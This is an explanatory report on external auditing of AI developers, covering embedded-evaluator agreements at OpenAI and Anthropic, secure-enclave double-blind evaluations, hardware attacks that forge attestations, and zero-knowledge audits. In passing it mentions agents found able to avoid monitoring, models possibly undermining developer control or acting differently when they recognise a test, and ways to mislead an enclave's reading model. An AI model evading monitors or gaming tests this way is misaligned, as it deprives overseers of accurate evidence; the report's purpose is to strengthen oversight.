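METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will see versions of the model saved during the run, the model's attempts at tasks, and the records of OpenAI's monitoring. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's AI agents. In October METR published the results of the first such test, in which it found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when that test began, so an evaluator could publish embarrassing findings about OpenAI even before these agreements.

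**Transluce** is due to start a six-week pilot in early December to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults in its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, gives the fullest public account of any of these agreements. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will be able to read the models' unedited written reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and documents from safety cases.

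The table compares the terms of the seven agreements. Where it has "unclear", the term does not appear to be public.

| Agreement | Access | Payment | Who sets the scope | Who can redact | Can the evaluator disclose cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | None, but free use of models | Unclear | Anthropic, for any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |
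| Anthropic and Accenture | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Unclear | Four agreed claims | OpenAI can request cuts, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and how they affect conclusions |
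| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal activity of models | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI can request cuts under its general policy | Unclear |
| OpenAI and METR | Models and records from one training run | None, but free use of models | Both agree on the run, then METR sets priorities | OpenAI can request cuts under its general policy | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests and documents | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI decides on requests for more access | OpenAI can request cuts, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Yes, if they meaningfully affected conclusions |

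Several AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme was much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, also said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

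The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz agrees, but still welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible partners and acted voluntarily. Slack messages matter because an evaluator who can request only named documents has to know that they exist. Engineers' casual messages might mention a failed test that never reached a formal report.

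Anthropic's terms give broader access than OpenAI's, at least for METR, but the public knows more about OpenAI's terms, largely because Transluce and Apollo insisted on publishing the limits of their work. The most worrying gap in the table concerns Accenture's agreement. It is the only one known to involve payment from the audited company, and it is not publicly clear whether Accenture can publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes.

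### Unreleased models and conversations with staff

Two of OpenAI's restrictions could matter more than ordinary redactions. The first bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model regularly deceived its users, it could not tell the public. Apollo argues for embedding evaluators largely because of the danger from models that nobody outside the company has used yet, so the restriction applies to the models where outside scrutiny would add most.

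Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee resembles the independent directors who choose a US public company's auditor. It could act on a bad finding, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, and Transluce has no comparable right to send the unredacted findings to a regulator.

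The other restriction, according to an explanation from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes, is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

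This rule is defensible because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement makes the company answerable if it is false. Financial auditors also prefer other evidence to interview remarks. But the rule lets OpenAI block a true statement that left no written record by refusing to attest to it. Apollo's right to report a refusal gives readers some protection, provided that it can describe the missing statement more precisely than "one point about monitoring", so that they can see why it matters.

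Evaluators' rights to disclose redactions also differ. METR's approach to risk assessment, published on October 14, lets it disclose any redaction, whereas Transluce's announcement mentions only a right to say if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A reader who sees no such notice from Transluce might not know whether OpenAI removed nothing or removed material that Transluce considered unimportant. Transluce partly makes up for this by promising to report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused.

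### Reports organised around claims

On September 30, 2026, Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which proposes that evaluators organise their work around a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. Many of the principles come from independent auditing in other industries. Financial auditors do much the same when they test a company's assertion that its cash exists.

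Apollo's work at OpenAI will test four claims:

- Training did not give models a reason to undermine their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not provoke models into doing so.
- Models have not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the rest. Each will give the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

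This format makes secrecy easier to judge because readers can connect each redaction to a particular claim. If OpenAI removed most of the evidence on training but little on detection, readers would have more reason to trust the conclusion about detection than the one about training. The format also stops a company from answering a specific criticism with a general assurance that its models are safe.

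Some of the four claims are still much harder to check than others. Apollo can test the second by running experiments on the models. To confirm the third, a completeness claim, Apollo would need complete records of what the models did inside OpenAI and some confidence that those records would show any attempt. The third claim therefore depends on the fourth, because a model might have tried something without leaving an obvious trace if OpenAI could not detect its reasoning.

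A report organised around claims may also miss problems outside those claims. OpenAI's four claims, for example, do not cover whether staff would act on a warning after detecting bad reasoning. METR's planned work at OpenAI leaves more room to find unexpected problems, because METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run and follow up what it finds, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitoring may have missed.

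### Cotra's objection to trusted verdicts

In her case for public evidence, Ajeya Cotra also challenges the idea of verifying companies' claims. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for it. She says the claims are too general and imprecise to prove or disprove cleanly, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for ways to test them.

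AI evaluators lack the settled standards that let an investor accept an accountant's short opinion. If two competent evaluators studied the same model and disagreed about whether it was safe, readers would have to look at the evidence to tell who was right.

Cotra also argues that industry-wide safety standards would require each company to know in detail how the others train and monitor their models, so that it could try the same methods on its own. Cotra adds that competitors find it hard to share such details privately, for social and legal reasons, and that earlier attempts have struggled. Researchers at AI companies therefore learn about each other's work mainly from what the companies publish, which usually lacks the practical detail they need.

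Cotra wants rivals to read the evidence and copy what works, but Anthropic redacts evidence from METR's work to prevent such copying. The conflict is limited because Cotra has safety practices in mind, and a company could explain how it catches an agent that misuses a password without revealing how it trained the agent. But some safety practices, such as a better way to train a model to follow instructions, would also help rivals build better products.

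The companies also argue that some evidence would help attackers, such as an exact description of what a monitoring system misses, at least until the company has fixed the weakness. This is a good reason to delay publication and sometimes to omit a detail permanently, but not to withhold how often the monitoring fails.

Cotra's argument is most convincing on questions where experts disagree about what the evidence means, and weaker on simple matters of fact. For example, a trusted evaluator can determine from the logs whether OpenAI monitored a training run on a given day, without publishing the logs or relying on an immature science. Since Cotra does not ask for full disclosure, the practical disagreement is over how much to redact and who decides.

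### Leaks and rival companies

According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed two precautions to stop embedded evaluators from taking secrets to rivals. Company employees would observe embedded teams as they worked, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time.

The limit on working for rivals is sensible for individuals but would do damage if applied to whole organisations. METR has only a few dozen staff and now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that has seen inside both companies can recognise when one has unusually weak monitoring, much as an inspector of accounting firms can compare their audits. Separate teams would protect the companies' secrets but make these comparisons harder. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off periods", which presumably delay a move to a competitor.

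Company observers in interviews are harder to defend, because an employee who wants to describe a problem may keep quiet if a colleague from another department is in the room. A company could get much of the same protection by logging the files an evaluator opens, without listening to interviews.

To prevent leaks, METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the staff evaluating a model see its answers. Its policy also tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model counts as a disclosure, because people could work out from a series of denials which models it does have. These rules make it safer for companies to give METR access, but they also prevent staff from hinting at an important finding if a contract keeps it out of the published report, so outsiders cannot infer from their silence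 that there was nothing to report.

METR's two security incidents in 2026 showed that careful policies do not prevent every mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers stole METR's access key in March and used it for three weeks. They consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which a model developer had given METR for free. A thief with three weeks of access to an unreleased model or a company's training records could do far more damage.

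Embedding reduces this danger because evaluators can work on the company's own computers and leave the evidence there. GovAI lists stronger security as one advantage of embedded assessments. But the evaluator may leave without the records needed to defend a disputed finding. The Wirecard investigators could reconstruct EY's mistakes because EY had kept its own working papers. An evaluator whose notes stay on a company's laptop should have a contract that requires the company to keep them and show them to a later reviewer.

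### The White House accord

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to the US government that they would engage independent external auditors or evaluators by December 31. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling that pledge. Mowshowitz considers this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise of employee-like access.

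The accord does not define "independent", as Avani Desai complained, and the evaluators in the agreements already signed have different relationships with AI companies. METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates, Accenture is paid by Anthropic, and Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A strict definition might exclude both Accenture and Goodfire, while a loose one would admit almost any consultant who owned no shares in the company.

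The accord also does not settle what the auditors may publish. A company could apparently hire an auditor, keep the whole report private and still meet the deadline. It could also choose an auditor who has agreed to a veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's earlier review. At a minimum, a definition would have to let the auditor publish its conclusions and disclose every redaction.

OpenAI can also meet the December deadline by hiring the evaluators, even if they have not published any findings by then. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI will run into January, and Apollo's four months will last until at least March.

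## Audits run inside secure enclaves

Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI work in offices or on computers that the companies control. This protects the companies' secrets but not the evaluators', which are mainly their test questions, because whoever runs a computer can normally read what is on it. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory. An evaluator can therefore use one to run a secret test on a secret model. In the summer of 2026, two evaluators did this with a commercial Google model.

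### Secret weights and secret questions

If an evaluator sends its questions through a company's ordinary service, the company can read them. Some may end up in the training data for the next model, which could then pass the test without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. A company can promise not to store the questions, but the evaluator cannot search the company's logs to check. The company can also learn from the questions what the evaluator is looking for, as Meta did from the Japanese regulators' searches for scam adverts.

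The evaluator could instead keep its questions secret by running the test on its own computers, which is easy if the model's weights are public. But companies will not give outside evaluators the weights of their frontier models for this purpose, and Trask and colleagues know of no case where one has.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of outside evaluation protect the evaluators' secrets especially badly, which makes it hard to fully trust the evaluators' independence or their results. Mutual secrecy therefore also helps the company, because outsiders have a reason to doubt even an honest good score if the company could have seen the questions.

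Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted, but this is far too slow for large language models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites reported delays of hundreds of seconds per token (the word fragment a model produces at each step). An enclave is much faster because the chip decrypts the data internally and computes on it normally, but everyone has to trust the chip.

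### How an enclave runs a test

The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A cloud administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. But the evaluator cannot tell from encryption alone which program is running, and a malicious program could send the questions to the company.

Attestation deals with this. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The evaluator sends the enclave a random number, called a nonce, and receives a signed statement:

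attestation = signature, made with the chip's secret key, on (hash of the software, nonce)

The chip's manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The nonce shows that the statement is not a copy of an old one.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, the software is public, and anyone who builds it from the source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. The evaluator can build the software or rely on someone else who has done so.

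A test then takes six steps:

1. The company and the evaluator inspect the code and agree on what it will release, and to whom.
2. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a cloud machine, and loads the agreed software. The party that starts it can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side requests an attestation and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
4. The company sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
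5. After both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result.
6. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key.

The first step is harder when the code is also secret. A company may want to hide how it runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if software can confirm that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include operations like adding two tables of numbers but nothing that can send data out of the enclave.

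Running an audit inside a secure enclave prevents a company's hidden code from leaking the evaluator's questions, but it doesn't prevent the company from using that code to cheat. The company could use ordinary arithmetic to make its model refuse any question that mentions poison, and the evaluator would not see the code responsible. The evaluator would also need evidence that the company runs the same hidden code for its customers.

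### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the set-up. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100, the first graphics chip (GPU) to support this kind of protection. OpenMined's program PySyft handled the requests and approvals.

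Anthropic and AISI each kept their material on their own servers, along with a fake version that had the same format. A researcher from either organisation could write test code using the fake versions, then submit it with rules on how the real material could be used. Staff at both organisations had to review and sign the code and the rules before the enclave would run anything. They could also check the enclave's attestation themselves. Only the researcher who requested the test received the result.

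The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. With everyone on a call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write and approve the test and get the result. Moving the material, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it without either having to give the other a copy of its files. It involved no real secrets, so it did not show that enclaves could protect them. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally hide. The trial used only five rows on one GPU, so it does not show how long a real evaluation would take.

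The trial used GPT-2, which anyone could already download. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* nevertheless describes it as a successful test on "frontier AI models" in which the weights stayed private to Anthropic, and says companies can no longer cite privacy, security or intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from August 2026, is more accurate because it acknowledges that the trial used public material and missed the central milestone of protecting both sides' actual secrets.

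### The 2026 pilot with Google's Gemini

Google, OpenMined and several partners announced on August 27, 2026 that they had reached that milestone with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One evaluator was AVERI, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, the first author of the proposal for assurance levels. AVERI used questions on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied them from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

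Only AVERI could decrypt the questions and answers in its test, and its staff graded the answers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score for the model became public. People outside the pilot therefore learned that the method works, but not how safe the model is.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) overstate the protection when they write for Google that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", as the joint technical report by Trask and colleagues makes clear. AVERI could not inspect everything that ran, because Google's model depended on some proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace with public code. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's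 operating system to confirm its hash, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google also owned the cloud on which the test ran. Enclaves protect customers from the cloud operator, but here the operator was the company that AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. Google could have read the questions only by subverting its own systems. There is no sign that it did, and doing so would have risked a scandal for a modest gain. Using an independent cloud provider would remove most of this doubt, but Google would then have to send its weights to another company's data centre, quite possibly a competitor's.

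The pilot was also small. Flash Lite, the cheapest model in a 2025 family, fit on one GPU. The largest models need many GPUs, so an evaluator would need a cluster of linked enclaves. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster could leak information about the model.

Running an audit in an enclave seems to add little computation. Trask and colleagues put the increase at under 5%, citing Nvidia's figures, and say the main burden is now legal agreements and code review. Standard contracts and software that both sides have already inspected would reduce this burden, since most evaluations by the same two parties would need much the same paperwork.

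### Checking the model that users get

The Gemini pilot gave Google's customers no way to tell whether they were using the model AVERI had tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step system that would let them check.

In an optional first step, the company loads its model into an enclave, which makes a smaller, less precise copy that takes less compute to test. The enclave then publishes an attestation linking the hashes of the two versions.

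During the audit, the company loads the encrypted model into a new enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log. An attestation ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, so nobody can later attach it to a different model.

In the last step, the company serves the model to users from another enclave. This enclave downloads the audit records, computes the hash of the model the company loads, and shuts down if the hash does not match the records. A user's software checks the enclave's attestation before sending an encrypted question. The enclave returns the answer with a signed statement linking it to the question, the model and the audit score. If the answer is harmful, the user can show a regulator that the audited model produced it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the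 operator of a self-driving car could use the same kind of record in court after an accident.

One of the hardest problems for an auditor is that a company may show auditors one model and give users another. Secure enclaves address this by reporting a hash of the model they run, which can be compared with the hash of the audited model. This works only if the company always serves users from enclaves, and every update to the model needs a new audit. Even if the hashes match, the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

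The system assumes that the auditor and the company distrust each other and that neither trusts the cloud operator. It also assumes that attackers may intercept messages, copy the machine's memory or return the machine to an earlier state. The design does not prevent anyone from blocking the service, and everyone has to trust the maker of the enclave hardware. In the prototype, Amazon made the hardware and also runs the cloud, so users would still have to trust the cloud operator.

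The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, reduced to 4-bit precision. It ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), summaries of news articles (XSum) and conversations that might provoke toxic replies (ToxicChat). Amazon's enclaves could not use GPUs, so the model ran on CPUs.

| | Four cores, enclave | Four cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
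|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU and cost about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost ratio of 21.7, but in their price table that is the ratio for processor cores without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from using processor cores instead of a GPU, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. They expect a version with suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price.

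For a small model, even the slow version might be good enough. If 3,000 test questions each needed an answer of 200 tokens, the prototype would take nearly four days and cost about $35, not counting the time needed to process the questions. It would be far too slow for a large model doing tasks that take a GPU several hours.

The attestation proves that the smaller copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. The more precise version of Llama run on the GPU answered 7.5 percentage points more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. If a company audited the smaller copy but served the full model, users would have to accept the audit results as an approximation, and the error might be larger for dangerous abilities than for toxic replies.

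Users also have to accept a test they cannot read. The auditor shares its code and questions only with a regulator, who agrees to them beforehand. Anyone can check that the model got the published score on that test, but only the auditor and the regulator can judge whether the test is sound.

### An auditor in a box

Much of the evidence about company practices, such as how staff trained a model, is in logs, messages and configuration files. The company will not publish these records, and a simple program could not interpret them. A 2026 proposal called the "auditor in a box" would have a language model read them inside an enclave and release only a short answer.

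Suppose a company has promised not to train its models on their own written reasoning, because doing so might teach them to hide bad intentions. An evaluator and the company would agree on which training records the enclave receives, the exact instructions for the model that reads them, and the answers it can give. Both would sign this plan, and the enclave would run nothing else. Each week, the model would read the new records and answer yes or no.

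A few lines of ordinary code check the reading model's answer and release only one bit from the enclave, whatever the model has written. A weekly answer can therefore reveal at most 52 bits a year, far too little to carry a training method. The company still has to choose the questions carefully, because a rival could learn from one bit whether the company uses a particular technique.

Longer answers are riskier. Duddu and He built a similar system for documents that contain sensitive details and found that a model in an enclave can still disclose those details in its answers. They trained the model to resist questions designed to extract the details and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that reveals them. In their tests, this made leaks negligible and lowered the model's performance on other tasks by less than 6 percentage points.

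The main objection to the auditor in a box is that the reading model may be wrong or misled. The proposal calls for a model with public weights so that both sides can examine it, but the company can then run an identical copy on its own computers and try thousands of misleading passages until one reliably produces the answer "no". It could then put that passage in a comment in a configuration file. Even without such interference, the model may make mistakes because the records contain jargon or because it has not seen a document that would explain them.

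The proposal's designers reply that a wrongly accused company will have evidence to prove it. The company could submit another document or propose a further question, and the model would consider it inside the enclave under instructions that both sides had signed. A public log would record every failed appeal, so it would show if a company kept trying slightly different excuses. Since false alarms are easy to correct, the evaluator can make the model quick to raise them. The designers would handle attempts to manipulate the model similarly, by looking for them, allowing appeals, and taking legal action over confirmed cases.

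This works well for false accusations but poorly for missed violations. If the model wrongly answers "no", the company has no reason to appeal and the evaluator does not know there is anything to dispute. A model that flags more records would miss fewer honest mistakes, but a company that can practise on a copy can find a passage that gets past that model too. Evaluators could plant fake violations among the records to measure how many the model catches, much as the Gujarat researchers repeated auditors' readings. They could also have several models read the same records and send a person when the models disagree.

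If the reading model were kept secret, the company would find it harder to practise on, but would have to trust a program it cannot inspect. For instance, the model could use a false accusation about something else to signal to the evaluator that it had found a certain training technique. Requiring a majority of several models from different suppliers to agree would make such signalling much harder.

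### The attacks of 2025 and the vendors' answers

All these designs depend on the chip not leaking secret data. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the AMD technology used in the 2024 trial, users must trust AMD, the standard encryption methods, the program inside the enclave, and whoever physically houses the machine. Cloud providers usually house the machines themselves, so users who distrust a provider's software must still trust the provider not to tamper with the hardware.

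In 2025 researchers showed how much depends on this last assumption with three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each used a small device placed on the connection between a computer's processor and its memory. The first two worked only with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published on October 28, worked against the newest server chips from Intel and AMD, and the device cost less than $1,000 to build, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, but a dishonest operator would have both that control and physical access to the machine.

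*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same weakness. The chips encrypt identical data at the same memory address the same way each time, so someone watching the encrypted traffic can learn from the repetitions. Fixing this requires changing the hardware.

The worst consequence for an audit is that an attacker could steal the keys that sign attestations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical software measurements, which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They could also defeat the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the processor's attestation. A company with a signing key could run any program, or none, and produce a certificate that it had run the audit. The evaluator might also send its questions to an unprotected machine.

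Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix. After the earlier Battering RAM attack, Intel advised customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to an encryption feature in some of its processors that offers additional protection, according to SecurityWeek.

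The vendors' answer is reasonable for a bank that rents space in a well-guarded data centre, where a thief would have to get in and open the right server. It is much less reassuring for an audit if the AI company runs the enclave in its own building, because the company then has both physical access and a reason to cheat. Schnabl and colleagues had counted on memory encryption to keep out physical attackers, but the later attacks show that this is not always enough on Intel and AMD machines. An enclave used for an audit should therefore be in a building that neither the company nor the evaluator controls, with a record of who has opened the machine.

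Guarding the building does not stop attacks that use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one such attack on a generation of AMD server processors, which extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing key. Attestable Audits could run each test on enclaves from several manufacturers. A forger would then have to break all of them to fool a user who insisted on every attestation. But each additional enclave would hold another copy of the weights and the questions, and breaking any one enclave would be enough to steal them.

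### Faulty tests and false records

Even with perfect hardware, an attestation proves only that a certain program ran on certain data. If the program counts vague answers as refusals, the certified safety score will be too high. Someone competent still has to read the test code, and the public usually has to trust that the auditor or a regulator has done so.

False records are a bigger problem for enclave audits that examine a company's records than for those that put test questions to a model. An enclave given the records of Wirecard's probably fictitious partner business would have reported the same close match that KPMG found, with a valid signature. With test questions, the evaluator writes the inputs and the model's weights have to produce real answers.

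Connecting the enclave directly to the company's data centre makes false records harder to supply, because the enclave can query the systems that schedule and run the training instead of waiting for staff to upload files. The company would then have to falsify records as it produced them and keep them consistent with one another. It could still run a secret training project on machines that the enclave cannot reach. A "no" from the enclave means only that it found no violation in the records it received, whereas the evaluator usually wants to establish that there was no violation anywhere (a completeness claim).

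To address this, the proposal includes an evaluator with broad access inside the company, who would decide which questions to ask, find the systems that hold the answers and connect the enclave to them. The evaluator would return periodically to confirm that the connections still worked and to look for anything new that they didn't cover. Between visits, the enclave could keep checking without anyone reading the company's files, which would suit small evaluators that now have to divide their staff between several companies.

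## Audits by cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data, and anyone can check it on an ordinary computer. Unlike an enclave, it doesn't require trusting a chip or the people guarding the building. Producing the proof takes so much computing power that enclaves are still more practical for most tests, but the amount needed is falling quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic published a system that can prove which model produced an answer, even for a model with 400 billion parameters.

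### Commitments

Before a company can prove anything about a secret file, it has to specify which file it means by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short value that ties it to that file. The simplest commitment is a hash. If a company publishes the hash of its model's weights and later uses different weights in an audit, the hashes will not match. To cheat, it would need two sets of weights with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a pair for a good hash function.

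A plain hash can give away a secret that is easy to guess. If a company committed to the word "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. The company therefore adds a long random number, which it keeps secret:

commitment = hash(file, random number)

A company can also commit to a million records with one short value. It hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The company can later reveal one record and use about 20 hashes to show that the record was in the original set, without revealing the others.

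A cryptographic commitment does not show that a file is what the company says it is, because a company could commit to a file of random digits and call it a language model.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A standard illustration of a zero-knowledge proof involves two balls, one red and one green. Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the balls differ in colour, without telling him which is which. Ben holds them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls differ, she is always right. If they are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

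Ana's proof has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Ben hears only whether he swapped the balls, which he already knew.

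A recording of this would not convince anyone else, because Ana and Ben could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. An audit needs a proof that strangers can check later. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to replace the verifier's random challenges with a hash of everything the prover has written so far. The prover cannot choose convenient challenges because it cannot control the hash. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zk-SNARK.

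### Turning a model into equations

To prove that a model gave a certain answer, a company has to express the model's calculation as equations. Scaramuzza and colleagues write the general form as

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where *C* is the calculation, *x* is the public input, *w* is the secret (here, the weights) and *y* is the public answer. The company proves that it knows some *w* that makes the equation true. If it has also committed to its weights, it proves that *w* matches the commitment.

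*C* may contain only additions and multiplications of whole numbers, which is most of what a neural network does anyway. Suppose a tiny hiring model multiplies an applicant's two test scores by secret weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The scores are 3 and 2, and the secret weights are 4 and −5, so the total is 12 − 10 = 2. The company has to prove that

total − (3 × *w*₁ + 2 × *w*₂) = 0

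A total of 2 satisfies the equation. If the company wrote 7 instead, the left side would be 5. Replacing negative totals with zero is neither addition nor multiplication, so the company uses a table of valid pairs of totals and results, such as (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and proves that its own pair is in the table.

A large model needs billions of such equations. The company combines them into an equation between polynomials, which holds only if all the small equations do. It commits to the polynomials, and the verifier checks the equation at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is one million and the verifier picks from 10¹⁸ possible points, a false equation has at most a one in 10¹² chance of passing. Checking a proof can therefore take much less work than running the model. The company also mixes in random values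 so that the verifier cannot work out the weights from the numbers revealed in the check.

### ZkAudit

Researchers had proposed zero-knowledge audits before 2024, but not for modern neural networks. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit that covers both the training of a neural network and questions about it afterwards. It works as follows:

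1. The company publishes a commitment to every item in its training data.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which the company trains on the items.
3. The company trains the model and proves, batch by batch, that it updated the weights correctly.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. Someone sends an audit question, written as a program to run on the data, the weights or both.
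6. The company runs the program and publishes the answer, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

The random order in step 2 matters because a company that chose the order itself could use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model without changing the data.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried four kinds of audit on public datasets. They estimated the costs from the price of rented cloud computers.

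| Audit | What the company proves | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Where a film really ranks among a recommender's suggestions | 900,188 film ratings | $0.42 to place it within 5 percentage points, $10.59 within 1 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change if the inputs or training settings change | The same ratings | $8,456 |
| Copyright | No training image closely resembles the rights holder's image | 1,020 photos of flowers | $108 |
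| Demographic disparity | Summary statistics for demographic groups | The same photos | $108 |

The counterfactual audit cost the most because the company had to train the model twice and prove both runs. For the image classifiers, proving the training would cost at least another $282 if the company wanted accuracy within 1% of normal. Proving one training step on a single image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision of the numbers, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

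These models were very small. The recommender had about one million parameters, and the image classifier, MobileNet v2, has about 3.5 million at full size. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that their $8,456 audit cost 0.07% as much as an average financial audit of a large US company. This comparison is too favorable to ZkAudit, since a financial audit covers a whole company and their audit covered one small program.

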